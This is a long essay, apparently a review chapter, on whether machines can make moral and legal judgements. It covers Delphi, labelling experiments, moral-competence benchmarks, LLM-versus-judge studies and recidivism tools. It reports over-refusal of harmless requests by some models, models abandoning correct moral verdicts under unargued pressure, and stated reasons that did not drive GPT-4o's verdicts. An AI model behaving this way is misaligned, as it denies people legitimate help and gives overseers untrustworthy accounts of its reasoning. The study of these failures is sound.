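Jiang and colleagues responded by separating two meanings of "normative". Philosophers use the word for claims about how people should behave, while social scientists often use it for what most people do or think. Smoking indoors, for example, was once normative in the second sense in much of the world. They said Delphi is normative only in this second sense, and compared it to the World Values Survey, which has collected the moral views of thousands of people since 1981. The survey shows which views are most common, but that doesn't mean the social scientists who run it endorse them. Claiming that everyone should follow the majority opinion would require a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues said they were not making.

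The comparison with a survey fairly describes what a careful researcher can learn from Delphi's outputs, but it is less convincing as a description of what Delphi printed. A survey reports what share of respondents in a particular country called something wrong, so readers can see whose opinion it is and how many people disagreed, whereas Delphi printed only the verdict. Jiang and colleagues themselves note that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe that most others avoid it, so a machine that repeatedly gives the common view could help to entrench it. Published surveys might do this too, though they show the size of the minority. By 2025 Jiang and colleagues were describing Delphi more cautiously, as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants.

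The two sides also disagreed about averaging moral judgements. Talat and colleagues recalled a contest in which the average of many people's guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. They called it a category error to treat morality the same way, because an ox has a weight that anyone can check. Jiang and colleagues suggested that if there are objective moral truths, averaging many judgements might bring us closer to them, just as averaging many guesses brings us closer to the number of marbles in a jar. They took no position on whether there are such truths.

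However, averaging cancels errors only when they are scattered, and where most of a society is prejudiced against Roma people, the errors lean the same way. So even if moral truths are as objective as the weight of an ox, averaging that society's judgements would not reveal them, and we could not check the result as we could by weighing the ox.

Jiang and colleagues answered another objection better. Talat and colleagues had argued that a varied collection of moral judgements is useful for describing people but not for telling them what to do, because the judgements contradict each other. Jiang and colleagues replied that moral philosophers routinely start with conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, much as scientists start with conflicting measurements, so only the finished principles have to be consistent. This is correct, though they acknowledged that Delphi does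 not resolve conflicts in the way those philosophers require.

The critics also objected to what automated verdicts would do to public argument. Societies gave up slavery and began to accept gay people because some of their members openly disagreed with the prevailing view. Talat and colleagues called a machine that turns existing judgements into rules "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to take part or answer back.

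If Delphi only reports opinion, as its makers say in its defence, then a housing office that let it settle disputes would be acting on a survey. The office would need a separate reason to think that majority opinion should decide whether a particular family gets a home.

### Children learn from examples too

Children learn morality largely from the people around them, and many grow up able to judge what is right. Critics of imitation sometimes overlook this and write as though learning from other people's verdicts could never lead to judgement.

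*Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) develops this point through a comparison with language learning. Recent research suggests that infants work out a great deal about language by constantly forming expectations and correcting them when they fail. Many theorists used to think that infants must be born with a grammar, because adults teach them so little of it. Infants learn about people in the same way. By nine months they can tell what someone is trying to do, and they later learn that other people can have false beliefs or hide their feelings. An infant depends on the adults nearby, so she has good reason to learn to predict them, and she predicts them better if she represents what they want and believe.

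Railton observes that artificial systems have similarly learned much of the structure of language by predicting text. He asks whether general-purpose learning of this kind could also make a system sensitive to ethically relevant features of situations, such as whether an action will harm someone. He means that the system would reliably detect such features and respond to them appropriately, which he thinks would not require human feelings.

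This reply refutes the claim that a system cannot judge because it learned from examples or by prediction, since the same reasoning would rule out judgement in people. But Railton also mentions that children of three or four will question a rule from an adult in authority if they think it harmful or unfair. So besides what adults approve of, they are learning something that lets them criticise adults.

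Whether any particular machine has got that far remains open. Children see what happens to people as well as hearing what others say about it. A child in the imaginary town could meet the Roma family and see them sleeping in a car. The housing program has only descriptions of disputes and the residents' verdicts, and if its answers began to depart from those verdicts, its training would correct them. A language model has learned from far more text, including the writings of people who opposed the injustices of their time. It could therefore more plausibly learn to recognise unfairness, but its developers may still train it to give whatever answers their labellers prefer.

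### Labelling facts and leaving the rule to the program

An institution that distrusted people's verdicts could ask them to record only the facts and have the program apply the institution's written rule. If a school bans short skirts, for example, labellers would say which photographs show a short skirt, and the program would count each of those as a violation. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same results as asking people to judge violations directly.

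The researchers invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about which dogs may live in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 photographs or short texts. Twenty online workers looked at each item and said which of the three features it had, without seeing the code. Another twenty read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. The researchers counted an item as a violation whenever a worker in the first group had reported any of the features.

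The two methods gave different results, although logically they should agree, since an item breaks the code exactly when it has one of the features. The share of workers whose answers implied a violation differed between the groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. Answers from the people who recorded only facts usually implied more violations. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments, 37.8% of individual meals, and 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

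For 11 of the 12 features, people who judged violations were less likely than the fact-recorders to report the feature at all, rather than reporting it and then excusing the item. Balagopalan and colleagues found that this gap remained when they told the fact-recorders the context, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it broke it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because wrongly finding a violation may harm the wearer, while wrongly calling a skirt short only misdescribes it.

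The researchers then trained programs on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgements of violation. The programs trained on factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as randomly corrupting 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data.

These programs used ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT and BERT for text, which are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in a current language model. But a more capable model would not remove the effect, because the difference is in the labels. A program that predicted the factual labels perfectly would still find more violations than people do. If prison officers tick a box for "aggressive behaviour" and a program turns every tick into a breach of the rules, a prisoner may end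 up with a worse record than if the same officers had decided whether he broke a rule.

The experiment is a limited test of moral judgement because online workers were applying made-up rules, and a person can judge correctly that a rule has been broken without asking whether the rule is fair. The direct judgements were still people's verdicts. If the town had a written rule against letting homes to Roma families, both methods would enforce it.

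### Correcting for ignorance and bias

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest collecting verdicts in idealised settings that reduce bias. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) had already proposed going further by training a machine to predict what people would say if they were informed, rational and impartial.

In one account, a transplant surgeon was woken by a call at 3 a.m. to say a kidney was available, and he had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get it. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. His answer that night seems a poor thing for a machine to learn. It would be more useful to know what he would say if he were rested and had all the facts.

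In 1976 Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote that Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it, and that if they were better informed they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to make such claims measurable. They would ask people which facts about patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney, then leave the facts that should not out of the machine's data. To measure the effect of ignorance, they would give some participants more information than others and compare their choices. To look for confusion, they would describe patients by three, six or nine facts and check whether people gave some fact much more weight when there were more to consider.

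The strength of this proposal is that it corrects people by standards they already accept. Hardly anyone defends a moral judgement by saying it was based on ignorance or favouritism. If a person changes his mind after learning what years of dialysis are like, there is good reason to think the later judgement is closer to what he really values. A machine built this way would therefore have a better target than raw verdicts, namely what people endorse on reflection.

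That is still a forecast, and the judgement it predicts may be unjust. People may remain prejudiced even when they are calm and well informed. A landlord might know everything relevant about a Roma family, feel no anger towards them, and still believe that they belong somewhere else. The list of biases doesn't prevent this either, because it comes from a survey. Most participants in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's kidney surveys agreed that race and religion shouldn't count, but the researchers admit that a different sample might answer differently. In the imaginary town, residents would probably list ethnic origin among the facts that should count.

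The researchers would also have to make moral judgements of their own. If somebody gives age more weight when there are nine facts to consider, the extra facts might have confused her, or they might have given her a good reason to do so. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that confusion and good reasons are hard to tell apart, but the machine must correct only for confusion.

They had not tested the whole method, and they say that ideal observers might sometimes be wrong, so an accurate prediction of the observers' views would only be evidence of what is right. They also do not want to replace the surgeon. If the prediction differed from his choice, he would have a reason to stop and think, or to consult an ethics committee if there were time. He would treat the prediction as one consideration in his judgement, and could reject it if he saw a relevant reason that was left out of it.

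### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

People's verdicts, even corrected ones, can be unjust, and moral principles sometimes give people reason to overrule them. In the method philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and, where they conflict, changes one or the other until they fit together. The hybrid version of Delphi was a first step in this direction.

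In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues propose using computers to test moral principles systematically against people's intuitions. Researchers would write the principles as formulas or code, and measure the intuitions of representative samples of experts and the public. They would run the principles on a large and growing set of test cases and look for conflicts with the intuitions. For each conflict, people would decide together whether to revise the principle or give up the intuition, and then the testing would start again.

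They illustrate this with a program that gives kidneys first to patients in better general health. The principle sounds reasonable, but tests might show that the program disadvantages poor patients, who tend to have more illnesses because they are poor. Most people who accepted the principle probably hadn't thought of that. They could then change the formula and test whether the new one caused other problems. A computer is well suited to this testing because it can check far more cases than a committee could.

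Computational reflective equilibrium comes closer than the other replies to answering the argument from the unjust town. A system that only imitates people cannot treat a common verdict as a mistake. Under computational reflective equilibrium, the residents' verdicts would conflict with a principle that ethnic origin is no reason to refuse someone a home, and everyone involved could see the conflict. The residents might then change their minds.

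But they might instead remove the conflict by dropping the principle or adding an exception for Roma families. A set of principles and judgements can be consistent and still unjust, so the computer's report that no conflicts remain would not show that the town had got the answer right. People would have to judge which side of each conflict had the better reasons, which is the task the machine was supposed to take over.

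Awad and colleagues describe a real conflict of this kind. A German commission set up in 2016 ruled that self-driving cars must not use people's ages to decide whom to save, but in surveys the public typically chooses to spare the young over the old. Better information might bring the commission and the public closer, as Awad and colleagues suggest it could for kidney allocation, where few people know what dialysis involves. If they still disagreed, someone would have to decide which one the cars should follow, and Awad and colleagues leave open who that should be.

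## Whether learned systems judge well, and how to tell

An institution that wanted a machine's help with such conflicts would first need to know whether the machine judges well. Measuring how often it agrees with people wouldn't settle this, since the people may be wrong and nobody has a list of correct moral answers to check against. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs of good judgement, such as whether a system's judgements depend on the relevant facts and not on irrelevant ones.

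### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A system performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations. Similarly, the essay grader that rewards rare words performs well on old essays without being competent to mark them.

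Such a grader starts to fail once students learn what it rewards. Haas and colleagues think competence is probably the best evidence that a system will keep performing well once many people depend on it.

Their definition doesn't require feelings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current language models would fail a stronger definition that also required motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

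### Why competence is hard to test

Language models have learned from most of the moral dilemmas that philosophers and psychologists have published, along with the commentary. A good answer may therefore copy someone else's reasoning. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. They propose cases that no model can have seen and in which the obvious guess is wrong. One involves artificial insemination and very complicated family relationships, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a university magazine that interviewed the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author.

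Another difficulty is that a small change in a case can matter a great deal or not at all. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if it protects a surprise party. Whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The paper proposes running each case many times with different details swapped in. A competent system's answer should change when a relevant detail changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. This test is useful because nobody has to know the right verdict, but somebody still has to decide which details are relevant, and that person may be prejudiced.

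Models' moral judgements can also change with the way a question is presented. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple choice and when it asked for a short free response. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that older models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A tester should therefore put every case in several wordings and formats before concluding anything about a model's moral views.

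Moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, and no test, however clever, removes this last difficulty. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that the models matched people's judgements when most people agreed. When people were divided, the models missed much of the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values.

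May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. The paper's argument supports a weaker claim, that nobody yet has tests that would show whether current systems are morally competent.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the subject in *Beyond Verdicts* and reached a similar conclusion. Most existing tests measure whether a model's verdict matches people's verdicts on carefully prepared cases. In an earlier paper with two colleagues, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), they objected that the cases come with their moral features already highlighted, and that the tests reward predicting a verdict over reasoning towards one and rarely check whether a model can tell when it needs more information. A test case might state that a prisoner is sorry for what he did, whereas someone working from a real file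 has to find the evidence of remorse among hundreds of pages, or notice that there isn't any and ask.

They instead had models and people write out which facts matter in a case, what reasons those facts give, and what conclusion the reasons support. Other people then compared these analyses without knowing who or what had written them. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), recounts that the models' analyses did at least as well as the human ones. When the team added irrelevant detail to the cases, the models did worse relative to the people. However, the study used only twelve cases, and Lazar now doubts such comparisons because length and style sway the raters.

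### The case for machine judges

It is fairer to compare a machine with the officials who decide now than with an ideal judge, and those officials disagree with each other considerably. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave about fifty American federal judges the same case files. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. For a defendant facing that spread, the assignment of the judge could matter more than his lawyer's arguments.

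The most famous evidence that judges tire is disputed. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reported that Israeli parole boards ruled for prisoners about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end, and that the rate recovered after a meal break. *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) replied that the order of cases wasn't random, because prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come last. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break could produce much of the decline. Hunger may still have some effect, but the study can't show that it is nearly as large as the reported drop.

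Unlike a judge, a program doesn't get bored or have a career to protect, and it can examine the thousandth file as thoroughly as the first. If it makes a systematic error, engineers can look for that error in every past decision and correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with fifty judges. But programs aren't always consistent. Posner and Saran cite a study in which older language models gave unstable answers when asked identical legal questions, on up to half of the questions for some models, even with randomness set to zero.

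### A war-crimes appeal

Experiments can compare people and machines on the same case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges. The judges heard a fictional appeal, adapted from a real one, by a senior officer. A tribunal had convicted him of helping an army that committed war crimes. The legal issue was whether knowingly helping the army was enough for a conviction, or whether he must have directed his help specifically at the crimes.

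The experimenters gave some judges an earlier ruling that supported the conviction and others one that supported reversing it. They also described the officer as either a remorseful man who had gone on to work for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. His attitude after the war had no legal bearing on the appeal.

Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. It tended to follow the earlier ruling, and the officer's character made no significant difference. The judges were influenced more by the officer's character than by the earlier ruling. The gap was widest when the earlier ruling supported conviction and the officer was remorseful. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it only 40% of the time. Neither GPT-4o nor any judge mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and three judges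 gave reasons that supported the opposite ruling to the one they made.

A group of 91 law students had decided the case much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran take this as strong evidence against the idea that GPT-4o was the better judge, since hardly anyone thinks students judge better than professionals. This seems hasty, because experienced judges may be better than students at many things, such as handling witnesses, and still be worse at setting aside their feelings about a defendant. The judges were also more likely to uphold the remorseful officer's conviction when the earlier ruling pointed towards reversal. That is hard to explain as good judgement gained from experience, though with only 31 judges it may be chance.

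Results from newer models were more mixed. Posner and Saran reran the case 14 times with different models and settings, and 12 of the runs were closer to the students. But among the models that could process the full documents (GPT-4o had worked partly from summaries), about half responded to sympathy in some way, and one of them was harsher on the remorseful officer.

In a side experiment that bears on competence, they told GPT-4o to decide first as a formalist, who applies the law as written, and then as a realist, who also considers morality and policy. It upheld the conviction both times and changed only the justification, as one would expect if its stated reasons did not produce the verdict.

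### A car accident in eight versions

Judges rarely hear war crimes cases, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, turned to a routine case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured while riding in a friend's car, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

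Which state's law applies depends on which state's court hears the case. Wyoming has a rule that judges apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which judges apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both people lived. They created eight versions of the case by varying the court, the place of the accident and which of the two people was more sympathetic.

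GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and followed the law in all 200 decisions. The judges followed it 52% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges significantly favoured the sympathetic party. The judges' results in each version, worked out from Posner and Saran's figures, show where the departures occurred:

| Court | Accident in | Both lived in | Law the experimenters counted as correct | Judges who applied it, sympathetic plaintiff | Judges who applied it, sympathetic defendant |
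|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 100% | 75% |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 18% | 33% |

Only about eight judges saw each version, so no single percentage means much. Together, the figures suggest that the judges disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, but under the experimenters' reading of the law, they should have applied it in 46%.

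An "error" in this experiment is any departure from that reading of the law, and the reading is disputable in South Dakota. Under the standard there, judges consider where the injury happened, where the conduct happened, where the people live and where their relationship is centred. A shared home state is likely, but not certain, to matter most. One judge who chose Kansas pointed out that the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment all happened there, and called the shared home "trivial" by comparison. Posner and Saran doubt that such a judge was wrong. If they are right, the real gap between GPT-5 and the judges is smaller than 48 points.

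It probably doesn't disappear. In the four Wyoming versions, where the rule leaves little room for argument, the judges followed the law only about 77% of the time on average, compared with about 45% in South Dakota.

Those two averages also don't show that rules constrain judges better than standards. Wyoming's law differs from South Dakota's in content as well as form, since Wyoming's is based on the place of the accident and South Dakota's on the home. Judges who found it natural to apply the law of the place of the accident would appear to follow the law in Wyoming and disregard it in South Dakota. No analysis of these results can separate the effect of form from that of content. The judges also had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they may do better in their own courtrooms.

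Most of the other language models fell short of GPT-5's perfect score. Gemini 3 Pro matched it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. GPT-4.1 scored 50%. It always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, so a test using only South Dakota cases would have given it a perfect score. It apparently applied the law of the shared home regardless of what the court's own law required.

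### Mercy and error

Some judges seem to have refused to apply the cap because it would leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages. A formalist would say that they erred, and that legislators should change the law if it is unjust. Legal realists reply that nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case, and that judges keep the law tolerable by softening rules in unusual cases. Other judges have shared this discomfort with caps. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and the Kansas court struck down this one in 2019, after the experiment.

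A judge who bends a rule may be exercising judgement or making a mistake, depending on what influenced her. The size of the woman's loss bears on what justice requires, and a judge who refuses to apply the cap for that reason would presumably do the same for an unpleasant plaintiff. The officer's remorse might justify a lighter sentence, but it has little to do with whether he committed the crime (though one could argue that it suggests he never intended it). So although both groups departed from the law, the judges in the accident case look more like they were exercising judgement, and those in the war-crimes case more like they were making an error. Whether judges are entitled to act on such reasons is a separate question about their authority.

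When judges depart from the law, they can jail people it would release, as well as release people it would jail. New York law required judges to decide bail only on the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime. Posner and Saran describe work by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose learned system forecast that risk better than the judges did from the same information. Using it in place of the judges could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

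A machine that always follows the rules may still lack something that a good judge has. The accident experiment couldn't detect this lack, because it counted every departure from the law as an error. GPT-5 would have scored 100% whether it considered the injustice of the cap and decided that the law must still be followed, or never noticed the injustice.

Lazar describes a more relevant study, done with Pattison and Manuali. They asked models for help in getting round rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, in situations where helping would harm nobody, and compared the answers with those to requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both at nearly the same high rate. Grok distinguished between them just as poorly, but erred towards helping, including with many of the harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished better, though they too refused some people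 they should have helped. Lazar blames the way developers train the models, not a lack of ability, but a prison service that bought such a model would get the same behaviour either way.

### Newer tests of moral reasoning

The tests that Haas and colleagues called for have begun to appear, and the results are better than sceptics expected. *MoReBench* (2025) offers 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each one, professional philosophers listed the points a good analysis should make, such as who is affected. An automated judge checks a model's answer against the list. Strong models earned about 60–75% of the marks, which seemed poor.

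Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that nobody knows how a philosopher would score, because the philosophers wrote lists and the models wrote essays. They gave the models the philosophers' task instead. On 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89.0% of what the philosophers' lists contained, GPT-5.4's covered 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%. Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' points broke the test's instructions by being too specific. After they rewrote 44% of the points in more general terms, the average score for 13 models' original essays rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

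This shows that the models know which considerations tend to matter, but it is weaker evidence that they can judge. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models whose scores went up. More general points are also easier to satisfy. Very small models also did nearly as well at writing lists. Mistral 7B, an early model that can run on a laptop, covered 85.7%. A test that hardly separates Mistral 7B from Claude Opus 4.6 is probably measuring something easier than good judgement, such as recalling the kinds of things people say about dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't settle whether the models answer for the right sort of reasons, and that their method can't check whether a recommendation follows from the analysis.

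*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a test marked by a language model assumes the competence it is meant to measure. The researchers avoided this by checking only whether a model picks out the same moral features when irrelevant material surrounds them. Lazar, who worked on the project, reports that they generated 1,000 short cases covering many kinds of moral concern, from family life to public affairs, and added distractions such as an unrelated chat transcript. Capable models mostly found the same features with and without the distractions, while a tiny model did badly.

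Their verdicts may be less steady. Zhu and Lazar cite another 2026 study, by Shaw and colleagues, in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30% even when the case was fairly clear. A model can evidently list the right considerations and still reach a verdict that depends on something else. Lazar also concedes that whoever summarises a real situation in a few hundred words has already picked out most of what matters.

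He considers reasoning about single written cases solved or solvable, and thinks the harder problem is whether a model's judgements are consistent with one another. With Ajayi and Chowdhury, he built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a slightly better outcome than the one before, and had models choose between every rung and a series of unrelated outcomes. A model with coherent values should choose higher rungs more often than lower ones. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this measure, and a model without the later stages of training scored 10%. People might not do very well either, but someone denied parole because of contradictory judgements would have good grounds for complaint.

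### Pressing a model to change its verdict

People who stand to lose from a decision will argue with whoever makes it, and a good judge gives way only to good arguments. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested how nine models respond to pressure that contains no argument. They asked 2,000 moral questions and 1,000 factual ones, each with two possible answers, and added a remark that experts or most people favoured one of them. The favoured answer was sometimes the one that the question set counted as correct and sometimes the other. They collected 972,000 responses, varying the instructions and the strength of the remark.

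On factual questions, strong remarks led the models to correct 40.2% of their wrong answers and abandon 31.8% of their right ones, so they had some ability to tell good pressure from bad. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell whether moral pressure is pushing them toward a right answer or a wrong one.

The numbers don't support that conclusion well. Before any pressure, the models chose the "correct" moral answer only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the answer key, pushing it towards the key should have the same effect as pushing it away, so the two rates would be about equal however the model responded to pressure. GPT-4o scored just 48.6% on questions that included commonsense morality, which is low enough to suggest a problem with how the researchers recast the questions.

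The instability itself is harder to dismiss. Models reversed over a third of the moral answers that had matched the answer key when a prompt appealed to experts or the majority without giving an argument. The rate ranged from 10.4% for Llama 3.1 70B to 68.2% for GPT-4o mini. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average to 50.7%. In most of the moral cases the researchers examined, the pressure had affected the reasoning itself, so a reader would have found an argument for the new verdict and no sign of the old one. Telling the models to ignore other people's opinions cut the rate to 16.3%, but also made them accept fewer helpful corrections.

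These were older models, the best known being GPT-4o. Even the newest models in Zhu and Lazar's study (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) predate those on sale in December 2026. Newer models may well resist pressure better. A parole authority would have to test the model it meant to use on the kind of files it handles, with someone playing a lawyer who writes that every expert agrees.

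## Assessing character, merit and desert

A parole authority has to decide what a model should assess before testing it on the authority's own files. Institutions talk about a person's character, merit, desert or risk, and often switch between them without noticing.

Character is a person's settled tendency to act and feel in certain ways, such as honestly or cruelly. Merit is how well someone meets the standards for a particular position or benefit, so a person can merit a place in a choir but not in a law school. Desert is what people are owed because of what they have done. Risk is the chance that someone will cause a particular harm.

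Assessments of a person's character, merit and desert can differ widely, as in the case of a prisoner who has served twelve years of a twenty-year sentence for robbery. His file might also record that he has taught other prisoners to read, that he failed the entrance test for a building course outside the prison, and that the bystander he injured still can't walk.

| Standard | What in his record bears on it | Decision it favours |
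|---|---|---|
| Character | Eight years of good behaviour, patient work as a teacher | Trust him with light supervision |
| Merit | Failed the entrance test | Give the place on the course to someone else |
| Desert | The robbery and the lasting injury | Keep him in prison, if twenty years was a fair sentence |
| Risk | An 18% chance of rearrest within three years | Release him if the limit is 20%, refuse if it is 15% |

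Someone could argue that his eight good years have also earned him something, which would change the entry for desert. But an 18% risk wouldn't settle that argument. Slobogin (2021) notes that even low-risk offenders often get long prison sentences. This is puzzling if prison is only for prevention, but it makes sense if judges are also trying to give offenders what they deserve.

Character is probably the hardest of the four to measure. In *Data Analytics as Predictor of Character or Virtues*, Weston (2016) doubted that anyone knows enough about character for lenders to try measuring it. He thought a narrower quality, such as a borrower's sense of duty to repay, might be more useful to predict. Some companies sell software that assesses job applicants' personalities from video. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) describes a test of one such product,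 Retorio, which scored the same video much higher after testers digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

### What it means to be flagged

Risk assessment looks easier to hand over to a machine, because its predictions can be checked against who later reoffends. Suppose 1,000 prisoners apply for release and 200 of them would reoffend. A tool correctly flags 140 of those 200 (70%) and wrongly flags 240 of the other 800 (30%).

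| | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 240 | 380 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 380 people flagged, 240 (63%) would not have reoffended. Prisoners who would not reoffend outnumber those who would by four to one, so even a modest error rate among them means many are wrongly flagged. The flags are still informative, since 37% of flagged prisoners would reoffend, compared with 10% of the rest. But the tool is right about 700 of the 1,000 prisoners, while predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right about 800.

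If the base rate (the share of a population that would reoffend) fell to 20 in 1,000, the same tool would catch 14 reoffenders and wrongly flag 294 people, so about 95% of its flags would be mistaken. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes something similar happening with a pre-trial tool built on 1.5 million American cases. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, and courts detained too many people as a result.

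The best-known American tool is COMPAS, which courts have used for bail, sentencing and parole. *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen, 2021) puts its overall accuracy at about 68%. Only 20% of the people it classed as highly likely to be rearrested for a violent crime were rearrested for one. It uses up to 137 facts about a person, but in one experiment untrained people who saw only seven predicted at least as well.

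When two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool also cannot be fair to both in every respect at once. Suppose 400 in 1,000 people would reoffend in one group and 200 in 1,000 in another. A tool catches 70% of the reoffenders in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group would reoffend. In the first group, it wrongly flags 280 of the 600 people who would not reoffend, or 47%. In the second, it wrongly flags 140 of 800, or 17.5%. Narayanan recalls the news organisation ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants at nearly twice the rate of white ones. An engineer could equalise the rates of wrongful flags, but only by letting the share of flagged people who would reoffend differ between the groups, or by catching a larger share of the reoffenders in one of them.

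### If the tool were perfect

Suppose the engineers removed every error, so that the tool flagged exactly the 200 prisoners who would reoffend. Narayanan similarly asks whether using COMPAS would be just if there had been no racial disparity. He notes a long-standing objection that locking people up for crimes they haven't committed fails to respect them as responsible agents. Jorgensen quotes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought it was unjust to detain someone on a prediction, however accurate.

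This objection has more force before trial than at a parole hearing. A defendant awaiting trial may be innocent, and detention takes away a liberty he would otherwise have. The prisoner is serving a sentence for a robbery he committed. Refusing him early release punishes him for a future crime only if he already had some claim to leave, for example because prisoners with his record are normally released early.

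A perfect forecast would also leave open what to do about the 200. Some of them might stay out of trouble if they had a job or treatment for addiction, and the forecast doesn't identify them. The forecast may even help cause the reoffending. *prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives the example of unemployment, where seemingly accurate forecasts of high risk can be self-fulfilling. If a prison offered training courses only to prisoners the tool rated low-risk, and the others left without skills and went back to crime, the tool's forecasts would look accurate.

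### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues argue that problems like these come from predictive optimisation itself and that better engineering won't remove them. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS and a tool for screening reports of child abuse. They then checked these against seven objections and found at least partial evidence that each objection applied to each example. But the eight were not a random sample, and much of the partial evidence comes from similar systems or the researchers' own analysis, partly because companies disclose so little. The study is good evidence that the problems recur, but it can't show how serious they are in a typical system.

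One objection is that these tools predict something other than what they are meant to assess. The child-abuse tool is meant to detect maltreatment, but Wang and colleagues report that it predicts whether a child will enter foster care or be the subject of several reports within two years. Both depend on what neighbours and officials do as well as on what parents do. A health programme used the cost of patients' care to predict how much care they needed. Black patients' care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the programme underestimated their needs.

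Choosing a better target can fix this kind of mistake, but sometimes no better target exists. Nobody has a record of the crimes that police never discovered, for example. And if the health system only wanted to save money, its target matched its goal, and the goal itself was at fault. Still, such mistakes are easier to find in an explicit target than in a committee's unspoken preferences. Researchers could expose the fault in the health program because it had a stated target to examine. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which often rank veterans above households struggling to pay rent and rarely explain why.

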